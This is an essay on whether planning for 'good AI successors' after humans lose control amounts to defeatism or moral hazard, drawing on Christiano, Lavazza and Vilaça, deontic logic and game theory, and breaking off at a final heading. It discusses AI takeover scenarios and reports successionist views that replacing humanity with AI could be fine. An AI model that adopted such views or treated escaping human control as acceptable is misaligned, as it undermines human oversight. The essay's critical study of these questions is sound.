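# Does planning for morally valuable AI successors amount to defeatism or create moral hazard?

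## What successor planning is and what its critics object to

Successor planning is work to make AI systems better successors in case humans lose control of them. Most proponents would much rather humans kept control, but they fear that humanity will fail to, and they think some of the AI systems that could end up in charge would make far better use of the future than others. Critics, some of whom share this fear, object that the work amounts to giving up early and may help bring about the loss of control it prepares for.

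Loss of control means a lasting state in which AI systems, not humans, decide the course of the future. A trading program that misbehaves for an afternoon before an engineer shuts it down does not count. Loss of control also differs from extinction, because humans could live on for a long time without control, although many writers on the subject expect that they would die. People who want to prevent loss of control mostly put their hopes in alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what people want, or in a halt, which means an enforced international stop to the development of more capable AI. Deep pessimism is the belief that neither is likely to come in time, and successor planning appeals most obviously to people who hold that belief.

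### Aligned AI and good successors

An aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves want it to do. This definition, used by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is deliberately narrow. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it believes its owner likes them, but the owner prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it is trying to do what the owner wants.

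A good successor is an AI outside human control that would still create a future with considerable moral value. Suppose an AI built to manage shipping escapes its owners, takes over the world's infrastructure and ignores all human instructions from then on. But it cares about other minds, and over the following centuries it fills the solar system with conscious beings who have friendships, make discoveries and seldom suffer. The system is not aligned, because nobody asked for this and nobody can stop it, but it may still be a good successor. If its only goal were to make paperclips, it would be neither aligned nor a good successor.

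Some readers of Christiano reject the distinction between an aligned AI and a good successor. They argue that an AI civilisation humans would judge worthwhile must share human values at some level, and so is aligned. This is right if "aligned" means "has good values". On the narrow definition, the two cases differ because people served by an aligned AI can still find out that they were wrong about what is valuable and change course. Once people have lost control to a good successor, they can only hope that its values were good enough when it took over.

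### Christiano's essay

The idea owes much of its present form to Christiano's 2018 essay *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* He imagines AI systems built by humans spreading through the universe and achieving their goals. This could be good because the systems are aligned with us, or because they flourish on their own terms and their flourishing has value. Christiano spends most of his time on alignment and calls the second possibility a plausible "plan B". If forced to guess, he would say that it recovers about 25% of the expected value that humanity loses by building unaligned AI, but he adds that more thought could move the figure down to zero or above 90%.

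An AI passes his test for a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so the AI's future must be worth more than that. This is a demanding standard, and successor planning can be useful with AIs that fail it. An AI whose future is worth 0.4 would be a terrible one to choose freely, but if humanity were stuck with an unaligned AI, it would be much better than one whose future is worth 0.01.

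Christiano often met alignment researchers who believed that no unaligned AI would be a morally valuable successor. He answers them with a thought experiment that he calls implausible. We simulate the Earth and let evolution run, restarting it as often as necessary, until it produces creatures with human-level intelligence and a civilisation of their own. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, we show its members the real world and give them control of it. They would soon overtake us, since they run on computers and might think a thousand times faster than we do. Nobody has aligned them, so they want whatever their history led them to want.

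Now suppose that every civilisation in the universe did the same. Each would give up its own planet and get a new one from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thinks that everyone would do better under this exchange than under a 10% risk of extinction. But a selfish civilisation could accept a new planet and keep the old one as well. He therefore proposes testing the simulated creatures before their release and freeing only the "nice" ones, meaning those that would themselves hand control to a simulated civilisation rather than run the risk of extinction. If one civilisation in ten passes, the search takes ten times as much work. Even a selfish simulator has some reason to be generous, because it may itself be one of the simulated creatures being tested.

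Commenters soon pointed out that a civilisation that would pass control on to just anyone is no better a recipient than a random one, so the test has to cover how well the recipients would test the next candidates, and so on. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* (2023), a commentary drafted partly with the language model GPT-4, objects that the test relies heavily on the word "nice", which is hard to apply even between humans. The objection seems fair, since willingness to give up a planet under certain conditions is at most a small part of good character, and a clever civilisation might fake it.

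Christiano calls the procedure hideously intractable and does not propose that anyone carry it out. He uses it only as an example. If creatures that arose much as we did would be good successors, then some unaligned AIs could be good successors, there are probably many others, and it becomes important to know which ones. This argument has some force as an existence proof. It supports much less about the systems that companies actually train, which are not produced by anything like the process that produced humans, and Christiano is most confident about AIs drawn "from exactly the same distribution" as we are.

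Christiano nevertheless calls the question of which AIs are good successors neglected and time-sensitive, and his best guess for the highest-impact question in moral philosophy. It was neglected because people had put very little work into it, even compared with the small amount they had put into alignment. It is time-sensitive because a handover is irreversible, so an answer that arrives afterwards is useless. His ranking of the question is more modest than it sounds. When a reader remarked that he did not seem to rank moral philosophy very high, he replied that this made it easier for any one question to top the list.

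Much of the essay, though, warns against enthusiasm. Christiano observes that many people feel they should be happy for our AI "descendants" whatever those descendants choose to do. Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), which calls for freeing our artificial descendants to "choose what they will become", is a later example of this attitude. Christiano traces the feeling to an analogy with children and suggests that corporations are as good a comparison. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxies in pursuit of some machine equivalent of profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything. He also argues that an AI can be a moral patient, a being whose suffering matters for its own sake, without having preferences whose fulfilment would be good. Compassionate people tend to confuse the two properties, and Christiano thinks the preferences matter most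 for the long-run future. He expects the confusion to get worse because developers will be able to make systems that seem very sympathetic. The topic scares him a little because it seems to offer "a license to hope for the best without any real justification".

The best-known advocate of asking the question raised a version of the critics' worry himself. He concludes that even someone who knew how to build a successor that would probably be good should strongly prefer to build aligned AI, because alignment keeps options open.

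How much there is to gain from choosing among successors depends on how much they differ, and opinions on this vary widely. *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the pessimistic argument that the main reason to expect any particular feature of minds in the distant future is that something actively wants it there, so an AI that does not positively want happiness will probably not produce much. Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that people often place a low value on such futures because of the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser. His evidence that the stereotype is influential is his own Twitter poll, which is thin support, and the intuition could be correct even if he is right about where it comes from. Christiano accepts the principle behind the pessimistic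 argument. He told a commenter that good things nobody is aiming at are unlikely to appear in morally relevant amounts, but he leaves open whether an uncontrolled AI might aim at some of them.

### An exchange about extinction

The philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça make a related proposal in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), though they are concerned chiefly with climate change and incurable viruses. They hold that humans have great intrinsic value and that we should try to avoid extinction. If extinction becomes unavoidable, they say, it would be better to leave artificial successors that carry some of this value than to leave nothing.

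Their successors are humanoid robots that learn by imitation. The model comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother prepares a robot to replace her sick daughter. Each robot would observe a particular person and take on that person's voice, knowledge, attachments and tastes. It would receive memories as stories, images and sounds. Nobody would copy a brain into a machine, and the two philosophers return to this point in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), their reply to another critic. A machine-learning algorithm would select the traits that all the robots share, presumably including rationality, an aversion to harming others and a tendency to appreciate what humans do.

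Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that such robots would be conscious. They still place the robots' value somewhere between that of a tool and that of a person, because the robots could behave morally without moral motives and might one day restart life from its chemical components, and so bring back conscious beings. The plan best suits a slow catastrophe. To prepare for a sudden one, people would have to build a stock of successors beforehand, while they could still hope to survive, which would make the proposal successor planning in the full sense.

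Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal, raises the worry that the plan may involve being "too quick to accept the prospect of human extinction". He adds that the effort might do more good if it went into prevention, including work on AI safety. He then partly withdraws the objection, because he finds it uncompelling and even irresponsible to think only about avoiding the worst case and not about what to do if it happens anyway. He calls this a fair response on Lavazza and Vilaça's behalf, and moves on to whether the successors would be worth having.

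He is sceptical here, because he thinks few of us would want many extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even with extraordinary skill at chess or the piano. He also questions the value of a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, all advancing their fields with no conscious observer to notice. He concludes that the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious, which makes the proposal an argument for studying how to build and recognise conscious machines.

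Erler's other objection, which matters more for loss of control, concerns cases where the threat is itself an AI. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors, if ready in time, might thwart a rebel superintelligence. Erler points out that whoever could build such a network would already have solved AI safety, and could use the network to save the humans. If instead the rebel system decides whether the successors exist, humanity has no insurance. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggested that the superintelligence might itself count as a "super-successor", since humans made and educated it. Erler finds this unlikely for a system that people designed purely as a tool and that pursues its goal in perverse ways.

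Christiano's plan B avoids part of this dilemma because it does not require a separate set of machines that could defeat the one that takes over. Its weakness is that the planner must influence the values of the system that escapes control, and a critic may well ask why people who could not make an AI obey should be able to make it good. Christiano answers only that this is a separate problem, which may turn out to be much easier or much harder than alignment. Whether successor planning is practical depends heavily on how hard that problem is.

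In their response, *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça deny that they are quick to accept extinction. They see no conflict between trying to prevent it and developing successors "like an insurance policy" in case prevention fails. Their reply rebuts the idea that the two are logically opposed, but not Erler's point about resources, since compatible projects can still compete for the same money and people.

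### What the work would consist of

Humanoid copies of individuals are an unusual version of the idea. People worried about AI would first research the question Christiano poses, including machine consciousness, since the value of a successor's future may depend on whether anyone is there to enjoy it. A laboratory might then choose between training methods partly by asking how each resulting system would behave if it escaped, including whether it would be cruel, keep agreements with weaker parties, and care about minds unlike its own. Researchers could try to test for these dispositions, but a system may behave well only while people can correct it. A more modest programme would aim only to make the worst futures less likely, such as one in which an indifferent AI creates huge numbers of suffering minds as a by-product of its work.

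Some of this work is hard to tell apart from ordinary alignment research. A developer who trains a model to dislike cruelty makes it a better servant and perhaps also a better successor. Other work makes sense only if humans may lose control of AI. *Epistle to the Successor* is an open letter that offers a future AI reasons to keep humanity in existence, including the chance of discovering further reasons later. It also allows that the AI might, on reflection, have strong arguments that humans should cede their existence to it. A defender will read that as politeness towards a powerful stranger, but a critic could understandably read it differently.

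### Three statements and three charges

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three statements with one another. Someone who makes one of them can easily sound as if they are making another.

- The ranking: if control is lost, better to these AIs than to those.
- The forecast: control will be lost.
- The welcome: losing control would be fine.

Successor planning strictly requires only the ranking, some chance that humanity will lose control, and some way of influencing which AI gains it. Let p be the probability of losing control, and let d be the amount by which planning would improve the future that follows. The expected benefit, before any side effects, is p × d. This is positive at p = 0.05 as well as at p = 0.95, so a person can plan for successors and still think that humanity will probably keep control. The benefit is larger if loss of control is likely, but forecasting that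 loss is different from welcoming it, and many people who make the forecast are horrified by what they predict.

Welcoming every kind of AI takeover conflicts with successor planning, because someone who thinks that any takeover would be fine has no reason to work on the choice between them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, comes close to this view when he imagines AIs that kill us all and asks, "is it so bad?" (quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*). *Why I am not a successionist* draws the line in the right place. It is sympathetic to a person who thinks the end of humanity is inevitable and finds some comfort in the survival of AI beings, but it objects to those who say that we should be happy with that end and choose it.

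Advocates have not always kept to the ranking, however. Christiano's test compares handing the world to an AI with a gamble that would probably leave humans in charge, not with handing it to another uncontrolled AI. He would hand the world to an AI that passed, so readers who think the essay welcomes some AI successors are right, though its conditions are strict. In one online discussion, a commenter complained that an author kept moving between several ideas and so hid the one that sounded "super-crazy and evil" when taken alone, namely that human extinction through AI might be fine if it led to higher utility.

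Critics make three charges. The acceptance charge is that successor planning is defeatist because it treats loss of control as settled while people can still prevent it, and gives others the impression that it is settled. The prevention charge is that a better fallback weakens both alignment efforts and the pressure for a halt. This would be a case of moral hazard, economists' term for people taking less care to prevent a loss when it would hurt them less. A driver with full insurance, for example, may park less carefully. The respectability charge is that serious work on worthy successors gives credibility to successionism, the view that replacing humanity with AI would be good or that people should welcome it, and perhaps also to accelerationism, the view that AI development should go as fast as possible.

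The acceptance charge is persuasive largely because people mistake the ranking for a forecast, and the respectability charge largely because they mistake it for a welcome. Clearer writing might therefore answer much of both. The prevention charge does not depend on a misunderstanding, because people who understood the ranking perfectly could still try less hard to avoid a loss that now looks more bearable.

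The three charges have also been treated very differently in print. Erler published the acceptance charge in a philosophy journal and answered half of it himself. His remark about resources is a mild form of the prevention charge. The stronger form, in which successor planning changes what people are willing to do about a halt, circulates mostly in conversation and comment threads, where nobody has to specify how large the effect is. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who writes on human extinction, has published an objection close to the respectability charge. A footnote to Torres's 2025 article cited Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal and objected to the sort of "digital eugenics" that it explores. Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, protested that he and Lavazza had neither called for an end to biological humanity nor said that one would be desirable,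 and that they had written only about an extinction already imminent and irreversible. The text of their article supports his account of what they advocate. But it also contains the remark about a "super-successor" and the suggestion that artificial successors might be morally better than us, and a reader who already suspects such proposals of making replacement sound acceptable could cite both as evidence.

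## Whether planning for a wrong outcome means accepting it

The objection that planning for AI successors means accepting a loss of human control is partly about the impression such planning makes on the public. But it also holds that anyone who works out how humanity ought to lose control, even a researcher working in secret, has already granted that humanity ought to lose it, or has at least stopped treating the loss as something people ought to prevent.

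The charge that planning for a wrong outcome means accepting it seems mistaken, because people have plenty of duties that apply only after something has gone wrong. If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise. If you return library books late, you must pay a fine, and nobody thinks that a library with a schedule of fines wants its books back late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls these contrary-to-duty obligations. Logicians have found it surprisingly hard to formalise them without deriving absurd conclusions, one of which is almost the same as this charge.

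### From a gentle murder to a good takeover

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm found the first of these puzzles in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* presents it as four sentences:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- Jones does not go.

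This is an ordinary situation, and all four sentences could be true together. But in standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, they lead to a contradiction. The first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, the last two imply that he ought not to, and the system does not allow obligations to conflict.

The same puzzle arises in the dispute about AI. Suppose humanity ought to halt, and if it halts, it ought to put all its effort into enforcing the halt and none into successors. Suppose also that if it does not halt, it ought to work on successors, and that it does not halt. A critic can start from the duty to halt and conclude that nobody should work on successors, while a planner can start from the fact that there is no halt and conclude that somebody should. Each will think the other has denied something obvious, although neither has.

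Nearly all deontic logicians now accept Chisholm's point that an ordinary "if" combined with an ordinary "ought" cannot express the duty Jones has when he stays at home, but they still disagree about how to express it.

In 1984 James Forrester published a harsher version. Joaquin (2023) retells it with a murderer named Smith in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, slightly shortened here:

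1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently (from 2 and 3).
5. Murdering Jones gently entails murdering Jones.
6. If one act entails another, and you ought to do the first, you ought to do the second.
7. So Smith ought to murder Jones (from 4, 5 and 6).

The conclusion contradicts the first line, yet every step seems acceptable. Line 2 means only that a gentle murder is less bad than a violent one. Line 6 is a standard principle of deontic logic, which I will call the inheritance rule.

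Now put loss of control in place of murder.

1. Humanity ought not to lose control.
2. If humanity loses control, it ought to lose it to a good successor.
3. Humanity will lose control.
4. So humanity ought to lose control to a good successor.
5. Losing control to a good successor entails losing control.
6. So, by the inheritance rule, humanity ought to lose control.

This argument spells out the claim that planning for a good takeover endorses takeover. Its premises are a ranking of successors and a forecast of failure, and its conclusion is a recommendation to fail. Planners need not forecast failure, so the argument really applies to deep pessimists, who come close to asserting line 3.

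### What it costs to block the argument

Nobody in this literature concludes that Smith ought to murder Jones. Philosophers take the absurd conclusion as proof that the rules are flawed, and they have proposed several repairs, each with drawbacks.

One repair replaces line 2 with a special conditional "ought". On a common reading, "given murder, gentleness ought to follow" means that the best of the situations in which Smith murders Jones are those in which he does it gently. Adding the fact that Smith murders Jones does not then yield an unconditional duty, so line 4 does not follow. This suits successor planning, since the planner's claim was already a comparison among bad outcomes. The drawback is that the conditional no longer obeys modus ponens, the rule that "if A, then B" and "A" together imply "B". We want to infer "you should apologise" from "if you have hurt your friend, you should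 apologise" and "you have hurt your friend", because a duty that never becomes unconditional would be useless to the person who has it.

Anyone who adopts this repair has to say when the condition can be dropped. The logicians Carmo and Jones, whose system the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, say it can be dropped once it is fixed. They distinguish what is fixed given the decisions people have made from what would be fixed whatever they decided. If Smith has made up his mind, the murder is fixed only in the first sense. He then has an "actual" obligation to be gentle and an "ideal" obligation not to murder, which he is violating. Their rule produces duties only about matters that can still go either way, so it never produces a duty to commit the murder. Similarly, governments and companies might have settled on a course that leads to loss of control but still be able to change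 it. Humanity would then have an actual duty to improve its successors and an ideal duty to keep control.

The encyclopedia objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide us when we cannot satisfy both. These seem to me serious problems for the system, but the requirement that the condition be fixed is useful without it, because it shows how planning could become defeatist. A planner treats the loss as fixed only by dropping the "if" and acting solely on what follows it, and needs a reason to do that.

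Another repair is to give up the inheritance rule. On this view, Smith ought to murder Jones gently, but it does not follow that he ought to murder him. Forrester himself suspected that this rule was the "rotten apple", and it also gives implausible results in other cases. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, the rule implies that Smith ought to have been robbed. If you ought to post a letter, it implies that you ought to post it or burn it. But people rely on the rule all the time. If a laboratory ought to test a model and publish the results, we infer that it ought to test the model, and without the rule we need some other justification for that inference.

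A third kind of repair concerns the scope of "ought", meaning how much of the sentence it governs. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied to Forrester in 1985 that the paradox rests on an ambiguity of scope. "Smith ought to murder Jones gently" can mean that there is a murder and that it ought to be gentle, so that "ought" covers only the gentleness. We can likewise say that there is a takeover and that the AI that carries it out ought to be a good one. Forrester had thought the adverb ruled this out, because "Jones helps Smith, who has been robbed" divides into two facts, while "Smith murders Jones gently" appears to describe a single act. Separating the gentleness from the murder requires a theory of adverbs on which the sentence is about an event and lists its properties, and philosophers dispute such theories. Successor planning adds another difficulty, since it takes place before any takeover,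 when there is no particular event for the "ought" to be about.

Someone might instead apply "ought" to the whole conditional: it ought to be that, if humanity loses control, it loses it to a good successor. In standard deontic logic, this follows from the duty not to lose control, because the "if" part ought never to happen. For the same reason, it also ought to be that, if humanity loses control, it loses it to a paperclip maximiser. This reading avoids endorsing takeover, but it also removes the preference for one successor over another, which the plan was meant to express.

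Joaquin's own solution is that "ought", when it tells an agent what to do, applies to imperatives and not to descriptions of acts. Under dreadful conditions we might order someone to "murder Jones gently", but no principle lets us derive the order "murder Jones" from the fact that gentle murders are murders. I find his case against the inheritance rule weaker. His counterexample is that Amanda's room being dirty may lead her to clean it, though it makes no sense to say that the room ought to be dirty. But the standard rule covers only logical entailments, and a dirty room does not entail that anybody cleans it.

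Joaquin reports that there is no consensus on a solution. This does not support the charge that planning for a wrong outcome means accepting it, because that charge depends on every step of the argument, and every solution removes or weakens at least one. A critic who keeps all the steps must also conclude that Smith ought to murder Jones.

### Professor Procrastinate

But suppose Smith has not murdered anyone yet. The murder is a week away, and he spends the week reading about painless methods. He can correctly say that "if I do it, I ought to do it gently" does not endorse doing it. We would still want to tell him that he could simply not do it. His mistake is to treat his own future conduct as something that will happen to him. Successor planning is more like this than like an apology, because people do it while they might still avoid the wrong.

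The standard case for this question is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith devised the original in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) made it central to its account of obligation. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from somebody else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but writes nothing, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but if she agrees, she will freely put it off until it is too late.

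Actualists hold that what she ought to do now depends on what she would do later, so she ought to decline. Possibilists hold that it depends on what she could do later, so she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her.

Both views have ugly consequences. Possibilists tell Procrastinate to take a step that will lead to the worst result, and would have to do so even if the student's life depended on it. Actualists let her escape a duty because she is unreliable. A worse case for actualists is a murderer who could kill nobody, but will in fact kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. They seem committed to saying he ought to kill one today. Possibilists object that he ought to kill no one, today or tomorrow, and could easily comply.

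Possibilists usually answer the objection about bad results by appealing to a conditional duty. Procrastinate ought to agree and write the comments, but given that she will not write them, she ought to decline. Chisholm's Jones had the same kind of duty when he stayed at home.

Jackson and Pargetter accept both verdicts in another way. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes their distinction between evaluating options and selecting the set of options to evaluate. Procrastinate ought to decline if the options are just agreeing and declining, but she ought to agree and write the comments if the options are whole courses of action. To accept both verdicts, Jackson and Pargetter must deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them, so they give up a form of the inheritance rule. They also insist that no ethical theory should make it impossible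 to do everything one ought. Their theory meets this requirement because if Procrastinate did agree and write the comments, it would no longer be true that she ought to have declined. A duty to plan for successors would similarly lapse if humanity halted.

### Humanity as Procrastinate

Humanity is in Procrastinate's position if it could halt but probably will not. Suppose, for simplicity, that humanity can either put everything into a halt or prepare good successors. For illustration, let a future under human control be worth 1, a future under a prepared successor 0.3, and a future under whatever AI happens to take over 0.05. If q is the chance that humanity would carry the halt through after committing to it, the commitment is worth q + 0.05(1 − q). This exceeds 0.3 when q is above about 0.26. At q = 0.1 it is only 0.145, so an actualist adviser would recommend preparing successors.

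A possibilist would ask why q is so low. Some of the reasons may be real obstacles, such as the difficulty of detecting secret training runs, but much of it may be that governments and companies do not want to stop. In that case, the more reluctant humanity is to stop, the lower q is and the stronger humanity's excuse for not trying.

The conflict is much milder if the projects do not compete. Procrastinate could agree to write the comments and also ask a colleague to stand by, and a possibilist would have little to object to. Similarly, humanity could seriously pursue a halt while a few researchers worked on successors. Possibilists should object only to planning that replaces an effort humanity could have made.

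The political philosopher David Estlund argues that "we won't" is a poor excuse. He grants that people are not required to do what they cannot do, but denies that this excuses them from what they merely will not do. In one of his examples, Bill dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to take it to the kerb. Nobody would accept his selfishness as an excuse, and it would not become one if everyone else were just as selfish. If this is right, humanity is not released from a duty to halt just because competitive or short-sighted behaviour is human nature. Being unable to halt would release it, and a defender of successor planning may believe that humanity is unable. But a low opinion of people is not enough to support that belief, which also needs evidence about whether a halt could be verified and enforced.

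Estlund also distinguishes what justice requires from what it requires given that we will fall short. He calls requirements of the second kind concessive because they concede some wrongdoing and specify what to do in light of it. Suppose a society ought to build certain institutions and comply with their rules, but would not comply if it built them. Then perhaps it ought not to build them, which would be a concessive requirement. The requirement to build and comply still holds, and it has priority because the concessive requirement exists only because people violate the original one. In *Prime Justice* (2017), Estlund describes the prior standards as "standards of right that are not occasioned by wrong".

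Successor planning is a concession in this sense, at least where people could keep control but choose not to do what that requires. It may still be right, but as Estlund writes in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *A Little Bit Utopian?* (2013), the fact that we ought to make a concession "can hardly turn it into a non-concession". A government that funded research on good successors and called this its responsible AI policy, without mentioning that it had declined to pursue a halt, would be presenting the concession as if it met the full standard. It would be fair to accuse that government of accepting the wrong outcome, even if the research was excellent.

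Philosophers influenced by John Rawls tend to disagree with Estlund about justice. They give principles of justice a practical role, which a principle that nobody will ever follow does not fill well. The disagreement matters less here, because a duty to halt hardly demands exceptional virtue. It requires a limited number of governments and companies to refrain from something.

### When other people are the ones who fail

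A single researcher is in a different position, because she cannot bring about a halt on her own. Actualists would tell her to take account of what everyone else will do. Possibilists would tell her to follow the best course she could follow over her whole life, but she doesn't control other people's decisions, except where she can influence them. On both views, she has to treat the fact that humanity will probably not halt as a constraint on her plans.

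If a colleague knows that Procrastinate will never write the comments, and quietly prepares some for the student, nobody would accuse the colleague of excusing procrastination. Even possibilists, who think Procrastinate ought to agree, accept that a friend who is asked for advice should tell Procrastinate to decline. They say the friend must also do the best she can, and her advice will not make Procrastinate write anything. Securitists, whose position lies between the two camps, go further and say that each of us should treat the parts of our own future that we cannot now control as we treat other people's behaviour. This supports the comparison because it assumes that other people's free choices are facts we may plan around.

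Woodard (2003) disagrees with part of this. *Group-Based Reasons for Action* argues that a person sometimes has a reason to play her part in a good group action even if too few others are willing to play theirs. In Woodard's later example, Sereeta votes for the Purple Party because the electorate could elect it and this would be best, although she knows that it will lose and that her vote will have no other good effect. Woodard notes that on the orthodox view she has made a mistake. If he is right that she has not, a researcher may have a reason to act as she would if AI development were going to be halted, perhaps by refusing to work on anything that presupposes failure. But Woodard does not claim that this reason always outweighs others. The researcher's part in the group action is also unclear. It probably includes campaigning for a halt, but people who were seriously trying to bring one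 about might still want a few researchers to study what would happen if they failed.

Governments and companies fall between humanity and the lone researcher, and their decisions make up most of the expected failure. Each can say that it would stop if the others did. In another of Estlund's cases, a patient will die unless one doctor operates and another stitches the wound, and surgery without stitching would make the death agonising. Both doctors will go golfing whatever the other does. The surgeon should not cut, since nobody will stitch, and the other doctor has nothing to stitch. It is hard to name a duty that either has broken, yet something has plainly gone wrong. Estlund concludes that some moral requirements apply to people together without applying to any one of them. In this case, each doctor must act if the other does, and it ought to be that both do.

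Two governments that would each halt only if the other did too may be under a requirement of this kind. But the doctors are not innocent, because neither would have stayed even if the other had. Some philosophers of collective duty therefore add that a member of a group can cite the others' unwillingness as an excuse only if she is ready to do her part once they are willing. This seems the right test for a government or an AI company. If it has publicly stated its terms for stopping and has prepared to stop, it can plan for successors on the ground that others will not stop. A government or company that would continue even if the others stopped is using them as an excuse, and is closer to the murderer who offers to kill one person today because otherwise he will kill ten tomorrow. It might argue that it ought to build a good successor because it would otherwise build a bad one, when it could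 build neither.

Whether planning for a wrong outcome means accepting it therefore depends a good deal on who is speaking. Deep pessimists often say that "we" are going to lose control and should prepare. A researcher who says this may be describing governments and companies that she has no power to stop, and in that case she isn't accepting the outcome. When the head of a company building the AI systems says it, the statement partly describes what the company intends to do.

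## Whether it makes a halt less likely by changing what people expect

When the head of an AI company says that humanity will lose control of AI, rival companies may conclude that he does not intend to stop and decide not to stop either. Critics of successor planning fear that it could have a similar effect even when the people doing it do not build AI. A halt requires many governments and companies to act together, and each is more likely to join if it expects the others to. Work on good successors may therefore make a halt less likely if it convinces people that a halt is hopeless.

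This signalling argument has four premises, and the planning does harm in this way only if all of them are true:

1. The governments and companies that would have to halt learn about the planning.
2. They read it as a forecast that a halt will fail.
3. They then expect less restraint from one another.
4. This expectation decides whether they restrain themselves.

People who dread every kind of AI takeover could still give up on a halt if they thought everyone else had. The argument therefore does not assume that the prospect of a good successor makes anyone mind losing control less.

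### How a forecast can make itself true

The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the general pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A bank that can cover its debts still does not keep enough cash to repay every depositor on the same day. If a false rumour spreads that it is about to fail, depositors who believe the rumour rush to withdraw their money before others do, and this makes the bank fail. Merton pointed out that this happens only in human affairs, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

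Game theorists model problems like the bank run with the assurance game, in which everybody does best if all cooperate but nobody wants to cooperate alone. Suppose a government must either race to build more capable AI or restrain itself, with these payoffs:

| | Others restrain themselves | Others race |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 6 | 6 |

Racing is worth 6 to a government whatever the others do. Restraint is worth 10 if the others also hold back, because everyone avoids the danger, but 0 if they race, because the government then faces both the danger and a stronger rival. If it thinks the others will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p to it on average, which exceeds 6 only if p is above 0.6.

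Suppose the government puts p at 0.65 and then hears that respected researchers are preparing for a world in which the halt has failed. If its estimate falls to 0.55, restraint is worth only 5.5 and the government races. A fall from 0.3 to 0.2 would change nothing, because the government was going to race anyway. Nor would a fall from 0.95 to 0.85, because it would still hold back.

These payoffs are invented, but other figures would produce the same pattern with a different threshold. The signal does most harm when expectations are just above the threshold, where a halt is within reach but still fragile. Someone who thinks a halt is close therefore has good reason to want successor planners to keep quiet, while someone deeply pessimistic about a halt can regard them as harmless, and both may be reasoning correctly from their own estimates. The pessimist should still worry a little, because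 if a halt is more achievable than he thinks, his work may be making it less likely.

The pattern also depends on governments preferring mutual restraint to racing against restrained rivals. If racing against restrained rivals were worth 12, say because the winner would dominate the world, a government would do better to race whatever it expected the others to do. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which forecasts don't change what a rational player does.

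### What people would infer from the planning

Researchers at AI companies may well come across Christiano's essay or the papers on successor planning in philosophy journals. But a halt requires action by presidents, and a president negotiating over chips and tariffs is much less likely to come across this work.

A company could keep its planning secret, but secrecy might make matters worse if the plan leaked. Outsiders would take the plan as good evidence of what the company really expected, since nobody had written it to impress them.

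People who do hear of the planning may mistake the ranking for a forecast. But even a real forecast by pessimists should change their expectations only if the pessimists know something about what other governments and companies will do. An observer might think the others will restrain themselves with probability 0.65. For that estimate to drop below 0.6, the odds must fall from 65:35 to below 60:40, so the observer must think the planning is at least 1.24 times as likely if the others are going to race as it is if they are going to restrain themselves. For the estimate to drop to 0.55, the ratio must be about 1.5.

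Those ratios are small, but much successor planning probably falls short of them. A philosopher who finds the question interesting would write much the same paper whether or not China was about to sign a treaty. But if a leading AI company moved half its alignment researchers to work on successors, its rivals would learn about the intentions of one of the parties that would have to halt.

The parties to a halt also have better ways to find out what the others will do than reading academic papers. Two presidents and the heads of a few companies can talk to one another, though they may lie, whereas thousands of bank depositors cannot ask one another whether they are about to withdraw their savings.

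However, each government has to guess what the other has concluded. Washington might dismiss the planners and still worry that Beijing had taken them as a sign that the United States had given up. A famous person's public announcement is more dangerous in this respect than an obscure paper, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 blog post, describes something close to what critics fear. Its author favoured a pause in AI development until a long online conversation with antra, a contributor to the group Anima Labs. Antra hopes for a fast transfer of power to benevolent AI systems or AI–human hybrids, and values futures in which many kinds of mind survive even if humans no longer have power. Afterwards, the author thought a proactive pause was probably neither feasible nor useful.

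But antra had spent much of the conversation arguing directly that a pause would fail, so the author did not need to infer this from antra's interest in successors. The author also still hoped for treaties to slow AI development by 2028. This one conversation shows that people who accept human disempowerment can talk others out of a pause, but it doesn't show that research on successors does so by itself.

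### Whether a halt is possible at all

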